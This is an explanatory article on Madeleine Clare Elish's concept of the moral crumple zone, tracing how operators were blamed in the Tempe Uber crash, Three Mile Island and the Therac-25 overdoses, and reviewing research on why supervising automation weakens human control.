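# The moral crumple zone and the blame absorbed by human operators of automated systems

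## What a moral crumple zone is and where the idea came from

A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Pilots, plant operators, clinicians and the people behind the wheel of self-driving test cars can end up in this position. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist then at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, introduced the term in the mid-2010s after studying how American courts, regulators and newspapers had treated aircraft autopilots.

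On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel was responsible for monitoring the car's systems and taking over in an emergency. Before investigators had published anything, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months after the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reported that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian. The car's factory-fitted automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show.

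Elish (2019) opens *Moral Crumple Zones* with this crash. She examines how quickly attention settled on one employee, the driver, when other people had written the software, disabled the brakes and designed a job that consisted of watching a machine. She does not claim that the driver did everything right.

### The definition and the car analogy

In Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone, people have "misattributed" responsibility to someone who had limited control over the automated system. A car's crumple zone is the part of the body that deforms in a collision, absorbing force that would otherwise reach the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the damage, which protects the reputation of the technological system. Since a technology has no interests of its own, this protection benefits other people. Elish writes that accountability deflects off the automated parts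 of a system and also off "the humans whose control is mediated through this automation", meaning those who act through the machine rather than at its controls.

The claim rests on a mismatch between who controls an automated system and who is blamed when it fails. Many people share control: the engineers who write the software, the designers of the interface, the managers who decide how well to maintain the system, the regulators who certify it, and the operator on the day. Some of them make their choices years earlier and miles away, and the machine later carries those choices out. But when something goes wrong, people look for an individual to hold responsible, and the operator is nearest. The usual account of the accident is then that the machine worked and the human failed. Elish notes that "human error" in such accounts generally means the operator's error, although designers and system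 architects are also human.

Elish's concept is for cases where people are held responsible for much more than they controlled, which excludes some drivers who blame a machine. In 1969 Milton Packin appealed a New Jersey speeding ticket on the ground that the cruise control had been driving, and lost. Elish and her colleague Tim Hwang, writing in Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*, thought the ruling made sense because Packin had switched the device on and chosen the speed, so his responsibility was in proportion to his control. Keith Baker's case is harder to place. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang 2015) recounts that in 1977 he argued that he had not meant to speed and that his cruise control was defective, but the court still held him responsible. If the device did fail, Baker had chosen to use it but not the speed, so he was held responsible for slightly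 more than he controlled. Elish doesn't specify how large the gap must be, and by using the word "misattributed" she assumes that some correct share of blame exists.

The car analogy is also inexact because engineers put crumple zones into cars on purpose, whereas Elish says that a human may come to serve as one "accidentally or intentionally". Interfaces, job descriptions and press coverage can shift blame towards the operator without anyone having planned it.

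She and Hwang did, however, describe a motive for planning it. They wrote in Quartz that as long as responsibility can fall on only one side, designers have an incentive to leave the driver "just enough control" for courts to find the driver at fault in any crash. Their closest example was weak. Google had published the accident record of its self-driving test cars from May 2010 to May 2015 and declared that human drivers had caused every accident. Ten of the twelve were rear-end collisions. These may be the most common accidents around Palo Alto, or the cars may have driven more slowly and cautiously than the motorists behind them expected, in which case both sides contributed. Elish and Hwang did not claim to know which, and neither explanation requires that Google set out to shift blame. The example also stretches the term, since the people blamed were other motorists, who did not operate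 the system.

### Blame in public opinion and blame in law

Elish says her article deals with cultural perceptions of responsibility, "particularly in an American context", not theories of legal liability. Even when she discusses the crash of a French airliner, she looks mainly at American news coverage. Where her definition mentions legal responsibility, she relies on her earlier work with Hwang on autopilot lawsuits.

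Elish's evidence consists mostly of headlines, news reports, official accident reports and a television documentary about a few well-known accidents. This is enough to show that the pattern occurs, but not how often, and she says that some automated systems fail without producing a moral crumple zone. She calls the concept a "provocation", which seems about right, because investigators can use it to decide where to look but not to predict what they will find.

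She does expect public perceptions to affect the law. Press coverage and accident reports can shape formal decisions about fault, and the metaphors people use for a new technology influence how courts interpret it. Public perceptions can also affect the people who are blamed, because someone who believes the accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

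The idea builds on an older worry about computers. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, that people would less and less often answer for the harm that computer systems did. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her reasoning. Nissenbaum took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the view that people are to blame for a harm when they caused it through a faulty action. For her, being accountable means stepping forward to answer for such a harm. She saw four barriers that would keep people from doing so.

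One barrier to accountability is that so many people work on a system that nobody can trace which of them caused the harm. Another is that people talk about "bugs" as if software errors were unavoidable, so a careless mistake no longer counts as a fault. People also blame the computer as though it were a moral agent, and overlook the humans who should answer for the harm. Finally, software companies own their products while denying liability for them, typically through licence terms that a customer accepts by opening a package or clicking a button. Unlike the other barriers, this one can protect a company even when everyone knows who was at fault.

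Nissenbaum feared that in too many cases nobody would take responsibility, whether from real confusion or to avoid the consequences. Elish says that when such gaps in accountability occur, the operator may "absorb" the responsibility. She says her concept does not explain why the gaps occur.

In both accounts the same people escape blame, even though Nissenbaum described people who blame the computer and Elish describes people who blame the human and excuse the computer. A clerk who tells a customer that the computer made a mistake and an official who attributes a crash to pilot error both leave out the people who designed the system and decided how others would use it.

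### How the concept differs from its neighbours

The problem of many hands, which is also discussed outside Nissenbaum's list, is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. Readers sometimes confuse this difficulty with a moral crumple zone, which arises when investigators resolve it badly by blaming whoever was closest to the controls.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. In a moral crumple zone, people hold somebody more responsible than that person's control justifies. Elish and Hwang doubted that true responsibility gaps would occur. They began their working paper by asking what happens when only a computational agent, and no human, is responsible for an accident. They concluded that "there is always a human actor", so the task is to find the network of people behind the machine.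 This position is contestable, but those who think some harms done by machines are nobody's fault can still use Elish's concept, because blaming the operator for such a harm would be just as mistaken.

The closest related idea is the liability sponge, a person whose presence absorbs legal liability that would otherwise fall on others. MIT Technology Review explained Elish's idea by saying that humans act like one. The two ideas overlap heavily, but whoever is held liable is not always the one who gets blamed. In the early lawsuits over autopilots, the defendants were typically airlines, while accident investigators and reporters wrote of pilot error. An airline can pay the damages while the public still remembers the pilot as the cause.

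Elish also argues that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. A group chooses its scapegoat and can choose anyone, including a person with no connection to the harm. An operator becomes a moral crumple zone because of a position in the system that existed before the accident, and anyone on shift would have been in the same position. This is why Elish calls the deflection of responsibility structural. The operators in her cases were also involved in the accidents. She says plainly that workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took actions that led to the accident there and made it worse. They therefore deserved some of the blame, but she objects that accounts of the accident didn't look beyond them for other causes.

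### From working paper to journal article

Elish and Hwang released their working paper on February 24, 2015, through the Intelligence and Autonomy Initiative at Data & Society, with funding from the MacArthur Foundation. They found that responsibility for accidents had stayed with pilots and airlines while autopilots took over more of the flying. In a second version, which followed on May 18, they describe the operator as a "liability sponge" who absorbs "in one concentrated place" the liability for actions that many parts of the system produced together. That version does not contain the phrase "moral crumple zone".

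The new phrase appeared in print soon afterwards, in a Quartz article by Elish and Hwang. They wrote that humans may emerge as "liability sponges" or "moral crumple zones", as if the two terms meant the same thing. The article dates from 2015, since it refers to Google's accident record, which ran to May 2015, as news from "earlier this summer".

Elish then presented a paper on the subject at We Robot, a conference on robotics, law and policy. The acknowledgements in her 2019 article wrongly date this presentation to 2015. The programme of We Robot (2016) lists her as speaking at the University of Miami on Friday, April 1, 2016, with Rebecca Crootof of Yale Law School as discussant, and links to a draft whose file name is dated March 21, 2016. Robohub's *Considering the future of law and robotics*, a video recap of the 2016 conference, includes the session. Tech Policy Lab's *Watch We Robot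 2015* (2015) links to all of the previous year's talks, and Elish's is not among them. Hwang did speak in 2015, but with Karen Levy and about how autonomous systems present themselves to the public. The acknowledgements may give the date of the working paper by mistake. *The Algernon problem* (2019), a column from April 2019, correctly calls the article a "newly published 2016 We Robot paper".

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2016) appeared as a preprint on SSRN, an online archive for research papers, on April 3, 2016, two days after the talk. Elish last revised it on March 15, 2019, so anyone who looks it up today will probably read the later text. The journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society* published the final article in 2019.

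The argument shifted somewhat between the conference and the journal. In the abstract for the talk, on We Robot's page *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, the human may become a component that "is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties, which fits poorly with "accidentally" in the same sentence. In the article, the component simply "bears the brunt", and Elish adds that the structure of a system and the media's portrayal of accidents may take advantage of operators "inadvertently". The liability sponge has equal standing with the moral crumple zone in the abstract but appears only in a parenthesis in the article. Elish had also promised historical cases from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare, but the article replaces warfare with self-driving cars, including the Uber car that crashed in Tempe almost two years after the talk.

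## Three Mile Island and Therac-25: when operators are blamed and when they are not

On March 28, 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor had been in commercial service for three months. News reports blamed the operators. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses a few years later, news reports blamed the computer. Elish uses the second case to work out when a moral crumple zone is likely to form.

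### What happened in the control room

In a reactor of this type, one loop of water carries heat from the core and passes it through the walls of thin tubes to a second loop. The water in the second loop boils, drives a turbine and returns as feedwater. If the feedwater stops, the second loop cannot keep removing heat from the first.

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission found that the trouble began at about 4 a.m., when the feedwater pumps stopped while workers were trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed, but a reactor core keeps giving off heat after shutdown. Pressure in the first loop rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should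 have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

At Three Mile Island, a control panel light went out when the electric power that opened a valve went off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The light indicated only whether this power was on, so it could be off while the valve was still open.

Backup pumps had meanwhile started to replace the missing feedwater, but a closed valve blocked each of their two lines. The valves had probably been closed since a test two days earlier. Elish writes that no indicator in the control room was linked to them, but the commission found that there were two lights, one hidden under a maintenance tag, and that the operator who checked the pumps noticed neither. Eight minutes into the accident, the operators discovered that the valves were closed and opened them. The commission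 judged that the delay added to the confusion but did not significantly affect the outcome.

A decision about another set of pumps ruined the core. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the first loop. The operators had no instrument that measured how much water covered the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the loop's pressure. That level was rising even though the loop was losing water, because water was surging through the tank towards the open relief valve. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, since they would then lose control of the pressure, so within a few minutes they switched off one emergency pump and cut the other back to a small fraction of its flow.

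The operators had some evidence that this was wrong. The commission thought that the falling pressure, together with a steady coolant temperature, should have alerted them to a leak. But more than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident, the operators could not silence the unimportant ones, and some readings that would have helped were on the back of a panel.

### How the blame settled on the operators

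Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story about a later report from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, opened with the operators, who had unintentionally made the accident far worse because they did not understand the state of the reactor. The story mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often so badly designed that operators could not work out what was going on. Both examples come from Elish's survey of the press coverage. The reporters included the design problem, but only as background to the operators' mistake.

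The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, gave a broader explanation in a film it was showing visitors that summer, which attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures. Time's *Human error is to blame* called this explanation glib and suggested that the company might have to edit the film in light of an NRC staff report. The magazine had reason to be suspicious, because the film also played down the release of radiation and the operators were the company's own employees. But the company's list of causes was close to the one the Kemeny Commission published in October.

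The sentence Elish finds most revealing in the commission's report says that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the major accident would have been a minor incident. This is probably true, since the core would have stayed under water if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. But the accident would also have been minor if the relief valve had closed, or if the panel had shown that it was open. Several things had to go wrong together, and the commissioners singled out the human failures.

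Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners more carefully concluded that inappropriate action by the operators was the major factor in making the accident serious, but attributed that action to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room, and the failure of several organisations to learn from earlier incidents. The training had prepared operators for normal running but had not covered serious accidents well enough.

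One of those earlier incidents is strong evidence for Elish's reading. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, so no harm followed. Two crews had made the same mistake with the same equipment, so the cause is unlikely to be the personal failings of either. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers clear new instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by March 1979.

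The commission's summary was still easy to misread. It said the main problems were "people-related" and did not concern equipment. The commissioners explained that they meant more than individual shortcomings, since they had found problems with the whole "system" that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants. *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, a news item from the American Institute of Physics, put the phrase in its headline, and a reader who saw only the headline would have thought of the men in the control room. Managers, designers and regulators are people too, as Elish points out about the phrase "human error".

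The simpler story, blaming the operators, persisted. In a 1999 PBS documentary, the journalist Mike Gray said that the Three Mile Island plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had not intervened.

### Perrow's normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a rival explanation in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies combine complex interaction with tight coupling, which makes serious accidents unavoidable. Complex interaction means that parts of the system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that the people running it cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the parts have little slack between them, so a disturbance in one spreads to the next before anyone can stop it. Perrow called an accident in a system with both properties "normal" because it follows from the way the system is built, however rarely it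 happens.

Three Mile Island fits this description well. The blockage, the stuck valve, the misleading light and the closed backup lines were each minor. Together they meant that the instrument the operators trusted most misled them when they had minutes to act. On Perrow's account, it makes little sense to ask why the operators failed to understand, because the system had made their situation impossible to understand until afterwards.

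This explanation clears the operators, but it risks clearing everyone else too, because it is hard to say that a designer or manager should have prevented an interaction nobody could have foreseen. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject that conclusion in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They name Three Mile Island among the disasters that people wrongly treat as freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act, for social, political and economic reasons.

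The record at Three Mile Island supports them at several points. The stuck valve and the operators' response to it had both occurred before at Davis-Besse. The purification equipment had been giving trouble for weeks, and according to Elish the plant's managers chose not to shut down the reactor to fix it. She adds that workers had instructions to cut corners when testing valves and recording the tests, to save time and money. A warning about the pressuriser reading would probably have been enough to prevent the accident, even if Perrow is right that nobody could have predicted this exact combination of failures. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had been asking for such a warning.

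### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had installed eleven in the United States and Canada. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits and government agency files. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent a dangerous beam. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more heavily on software for this protection, most of it written by one programmer. The company's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors.

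Investigators learned most from two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On March 21, 1986, an operator was preparing to give a man 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) of electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the slip, moved the cursor up and corrected it. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on its side explained only as a "dose input 2" error. The display also showed a dose far below the one prescribed. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The man had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months after the accident. Later simulations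 gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

Pressing the key was reasonable, given what she knew. In testimony reproduced in *The Operator Interface*, a Therac-25 operator described stoppages as routine and said her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Staff who see that many harmless warnings have little reason to treat the next one as an emergency.

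Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, with the same result. The patient died on May 1. This time the operator remembered what she had typed, and she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked to repeat it. According to Leveson and Turner, they found that the fault appeared only when the operator edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced typist would. Different parts of the software shared data without proper coordination, so a fast correction could leave the machine set up partly for one beam and partly for the other. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster.

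A physicist at the University of Chicago later found the same error in the older Therac-20, where its only effect was to blow fuses and trip circuit breakers when students typed erratically. The Therac-20 had the hardware protection that AECL left out of the Therac-25, and this protection kept the beam from turning on.

A 1986 New York Times headline attributed the Therac-25 overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", and the article opened with a computer malfunction. It did not focus on the operator, who had pressed the key to proceed after an error message.

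### Three differences between the cases

Elish finds three differences that might explain why the operators took the blame at Three Mile Island and not in the Therac-25 accidents.

| Elish's difference | Three Mile Island | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|
| How soon the public heard | At once, before investigators had established the causes | After months of inquiry, when fault already lay with the manufacturer |
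| What the operator could know and do | Knew that the plant was malfunctioning, but lacked the information or authority to put it right | Had no way of knowing about an overdose except from a patient's pain |
| Whether the system performed as designed | Yes; the faults lay in its design and maintenance | No; a software error produced the overdose |

All three are plausible. When reporters write about an accident before anyone knows the cause, the people in the control room are the most visible candidates for blame. An operator who knew that something was wrong seems to have had a chance to prevent the accident. And if every component met its specification, investigators looking for a faulty part may be left with only the operator to blame.

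The last of these would matter most for other accidents. Leveson and Turner say that coding errors like the one at Tyler are unusual. In most computer-related accidents, the software met its specification, but the specification omitted a condition that arose in practice. If Elish is right, operators are exposed to blame in most accidents of this kind.

### Testing the explanation

The two cases differ in all three respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference, if any, matters. They differ in other ways too. Three Mile Island was a single event that frightened a whole region, while the Therac-25 overdoses happened one at a time, over a year and a half, at four treatment centres in the United States and Canada.

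The operators' actions also differed. At Three Mile Island they overrode a safety system that had started automatically, whereas the Tyler operator pressed a key that the interface presented as the normal next step. Overriding a machine looks more like causing the accident than following its prompts does, which could explain much of the difference in blame.

Each of Elish's differences is also less clear than the table suggests. She says the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, which happened in June 1985. But the newspaper story she cites dates from 1986 and mentions two patients at one centre, one of whom had died. If these were the Tyler patients, the story appeared between May and August of that year, about a year after the first overdose and only months after the two it described. By then AECL had filed an accident report and the Food and Drug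 Administration had declared the machine defective. The coverage probably depended on reporters having a finding to report, however long that had taken. But a late finding may not help, since the Kemeny Commission's had little effect on the popular story of Three Mile Island.

The Tyler operator also had some information, because the machine displayed an error message. She was at the controls for both accidents, which could easily have made her a suspect. But with her memory of what happened and Hager's persistence, the two of them were able to demonstrate the fault in a way that anyone could repeat.

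The claim that Three Mile Island "performed as designed" is the weakest of the three, because the relief valve stuck. Elish's description fits the automatic shutdown and the emergency pumps, but the stuck valve was an equipment failure, and the operators were still blamed. Conversely, Leveson and Turner consider the coding error in the Therac-25 less important than the unsafe design of its software as a whole.

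The earlier overdoses complicate the contrast further, because the manufacturer and the hospitals at first doubted that the machine was at fault. In Marietta, Georgia, the first patient told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible, and the patient's oncologist attributed the reddening to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL accepted that its machine might have failed, but suspected a faulty switch. Staff in Yakima, Washington, even X-rayed a patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem. According to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*, investigators assumed that hardware was responsible and did not examine the software.

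None of these explanations blamed the operator. Leveson and Turner report that AECL, in its letter to the Yakima hospital, ruled out operator error as well as machine malfunction. The company was denying that an overdose could have happened, and blaming an operator would have meant admitting that the machine could deliver one. An accident has to be acknowledged before anyone can be blamed for it. Nobody could deny the accident at Three Mile Island for long, but AECL denied the Therac-25 overdoses until Hager could reproduce the fault at will, and by then the evidence pointed to the software.

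The operators escaped blame, but that did not make the people who developed the machine answer for it. The programmer left AECL in 1986. In one lawsuit, lawyers asked AECL employees about the programmer's education and experience, and none of them could provide any information. The parties settled before the programmer testified.

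## Why supervising automation weakens an operator's control

Elish's definition depends on the operator having limited control, but an operator can have limited control and still have full authority. The crew at Three Mile Island had the authority to run the emergency pumps or switch them off, but no instrument showed them how much water covered the core. Authority is easy to grant, since a designer can add an override switch or an employer can add a line to a job description. To use it, an operator needs to know what the machine is doing, to have practised recently and to have enough time. Automation tends to reduce all three without reducing the authority.

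Some operators' jobs are more automated than others. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) summarises what the driver and the system each do at every level.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over if the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
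| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver |
| 4 and 5 | System | System | System |

At level 2 the car drives and the person watches it. At level 3 the person can stop watching but must still take over when the automation fails. A pilot who monitors an autopilot, or a technician who monitors a chemical plant, is in roughly the same position as the level 2 driver.

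### The work that designers cannot automate

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge traced much of the problem to how designers think about operators. A designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. But the designer can automate only what somebody can specify in advance, so the operator is left with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", which tend to include the rare and difficult ones. The person whom the designer did not trust with routine work is then responsible for handling emergencies, without the practice that routine work used to provide.

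She found a similar irony in monitoring. Engineers install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and consider more factors. For the same reasons, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and human judgement may not be reliable enough for that if it was too poor to make the decision in the first place.

This was an argument, not an experimental finding, and it doesn't hold for every task. Checking can be much easier than doing. For example, a passenger who could never program a self-driving car can see that it is heading for a wall. The argument is strongest when a wrong output looks much like a right one.

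### Watching for something that rarely happens

Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. McWilliams and Ward put most of the decline in vigilance in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. People are also slower to respond to rare signals than to frequent ones, and more likely to miss them, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*.

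Most of this evidence comes from people watching a screen in an experiment. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) instead tested professionals at their own job. They put sixteen active Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator and counted the calls they made when the aircraft approached or left an assigned altitude. These calls are part of the monitoring role that airlines gave to one of the two pilots in response to a 1972 crash, in which an airliner descended into the Florida Everglades while its crew worked on a burned-out landing-gear light.

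The pilots missed 35 of 142 calls, or 25%, and only one pilot made every call. They made 82% of the calls when they were free to monitor, but only 42% when they were talking to air traffic control or the other pilot, or operating the aircraft's systems. Even so, 20 of the 35 misses came when the pilots were free to monitor. The experimenter also asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and 36% of the time it was unrelated to the flight.

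The pilots' performance did not decline over time, which seems to contradict the laboratory studies. But each stretch of flying lasted only about 16 minutes, and the pilots rarely went more than a few minutes without an interruption. The interruptions may have prevented the usual decline while causing other misses. Casner and Schooler conclude that monitors fail whether they concentrate, get distracted or daydream. That is too strong, since the pilots made three-quarters of their calls and a missed call is much less serious than a crash. Still, they missed the rest despite being experienced, having a formal duty to monitor and having a researcher sitting behind them.

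Faults in a reliable system occur much less often than altitude calls. Suppose a system develops a fault that needs human intervention once every 1,000 hours on average. A supervisor who works 40 hours a week will see one about every 25 weeks. If the faults occur at random, roughly one supervisor in seven will see none in a 50-week working year. When a fault does occur, the supervisor may have ten seconds to act, after an average of 1,000 hours of watching.

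A company with 1,000 such supervisors, however, will have about 40 of these faults every week, so an event that surprises the operator can be routine for the company that designed the job. The company can learn what the faults look like, how often people miss them and which shifts are worst.

Making the machine more reliable makes the supervisor's task harder. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one partly automated car whose driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes a more extreme case, in which operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would meet such a failure once in 5,000 years. An operator in that job who expects an uneventful shift will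 almost certainly be right, so the expectation is hardly a character flaw.

### Skills that fade without use

Bainbridge illustrated the loss of manual skill with a routine task, moving an industrial process from one steady level to another. An experienced operator does this quickly and smoothly, in a few actions. An inexperienced operator overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring the automation may have lost this skill. When they take over during a fault, they cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

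Operators also lose knowledge, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have had those skills.

She compared novices with experts, so her study shows how much skill matters but not how quickly a person loses it. More direct evidence has begun to appear in medicine. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI system's recommendations became worse at diagnosis without it. How much skill an operator loses probably depends on the task and on how often they still do it unaided.

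### Losing track of what the machine is doing

Automated systems usually have several modes, settings that change what the machine does and what it leaves to the operator. The Uber test car's factory-fitted automatic braking, for instance, was not available while Uber's software was driving. An operator who mistakes the mode can take an action that would be sensible in another one. Sometimes the machine's display misleads the operator. The Therac-25's display showed that the beam was ready when the machine was set up partly for electrons and partly for X-rays.

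Automation can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge pointed out that a control system keeps correcting for a problem, so the readings stay normal until the system can no longer compensate. The operator then faces an emergency without warning. Researchers call such events automation surprises, and *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* notes that operators may struggle to find the source of the problem and to choose the right response.

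*Thoughts in Flight* casts doubt on the theory that automation frees a pilot to think ahead. It cites experiments in which pilots who were using a lot of automation could not answer basic questions about their situation or did not know where they were. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Casner and Schooler's own study had 18 experienced pilots fly an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a 747 simulator, with as much automation as they liked, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking. The pilots often reported thoughts unrelated to the flight when the automation was working well. Their attention had drifted from the flight as a whole, so these results provide little evidence about how often pilots mistake one automation mode for another.

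### Taking over at short notice

The handoff problem is the difficulty people have in taking over safely when automation suddenly returns control to them. Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and partly made decisions, which they could not get from a glance at the instruments. A supervisor who must take over at once lacks these and has to act on very little information.

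When a car's automation fails, the driver may have only seconds to respond. Researchers study these responses by staging failures in driving simulators. The automation switches itself off or fails to detect an obstacle, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to brake or swerve. McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 papers on drivers' attention under partial automation, most of which used staged failures. Drivers using automation commonly responded more slowly than people who had been driving themselves, and their responses were slower the longer the automation had been driving. The review left out studies in which drivers had anything else to do, so phones and conversation can't explain the delay. On real roads, drivers are more likely to pick up a phone when the car is driving, which presumably slows their responses further.

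At 70 miles an hour, a car travels another 31 metres for every extra second the driver takes to respond. Reaction times also understate how long a driver needs to regain control, because they measure only the first response, such as braking. The driver may still not know why the automation disengaged or what is in the next lane, and swerving before finding out can be more dangerous than swerving late.

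Bainbridge concluded that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build it. On this view, relying on an operator to rescue the system within seconds is the designer's mistake.

### Accepting the machine's answer

An operator who is awake, practised and well informed may still accept a wrong output because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School ran three experiments on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider this broader than automation bias, but their experiments test the same failure to check.

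The researchers used seven puzzles, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

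People working alone got 45.8% of answers right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Chatbot users rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Participants who consulted the faulty chatbot followed it about 80% of the time. This figure overstates the harm, because many of them would have reached the same answer alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is the better measure. But participants opened the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, so consulting it probably lowered accuracy by closer to 27 percentage points, assuming it had no effect on people who left it closed.

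Many operators have the machine's output in front of them all the time, rather than choosing when to consult it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested both arrangements in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI system's answers were nearly always wrong, and let them decline to answer. In one experiment, the advice appeared on the screen automatically. With no money at stake, people declined 35% of the time without the advice and 1% of the time with it. In another, access to the system cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. For an operator, the equivalent of answering instead of declining would be failing to stop the process or call for help when unsure.

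These participants were answering puzzles and film trivia, with no training for the task and nobody's safety at risk. A trained operator might check more carefully, but physical danger does not reliably make people check. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, The Straits Times' version of a Financial Times column, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. The column gives no details of the experiment's design, and those drivers may have reacted too slowly rather than trusted the car too much.

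### What improves supervision

These weaknesses can be reduced. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the faulty answers they received, while the other participants rejected 20%, but they still followed the faulty chatbot more often than not. Marcoccia and colleagues found that paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the AI system less and answer more accurately, but those people were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people without access to it.

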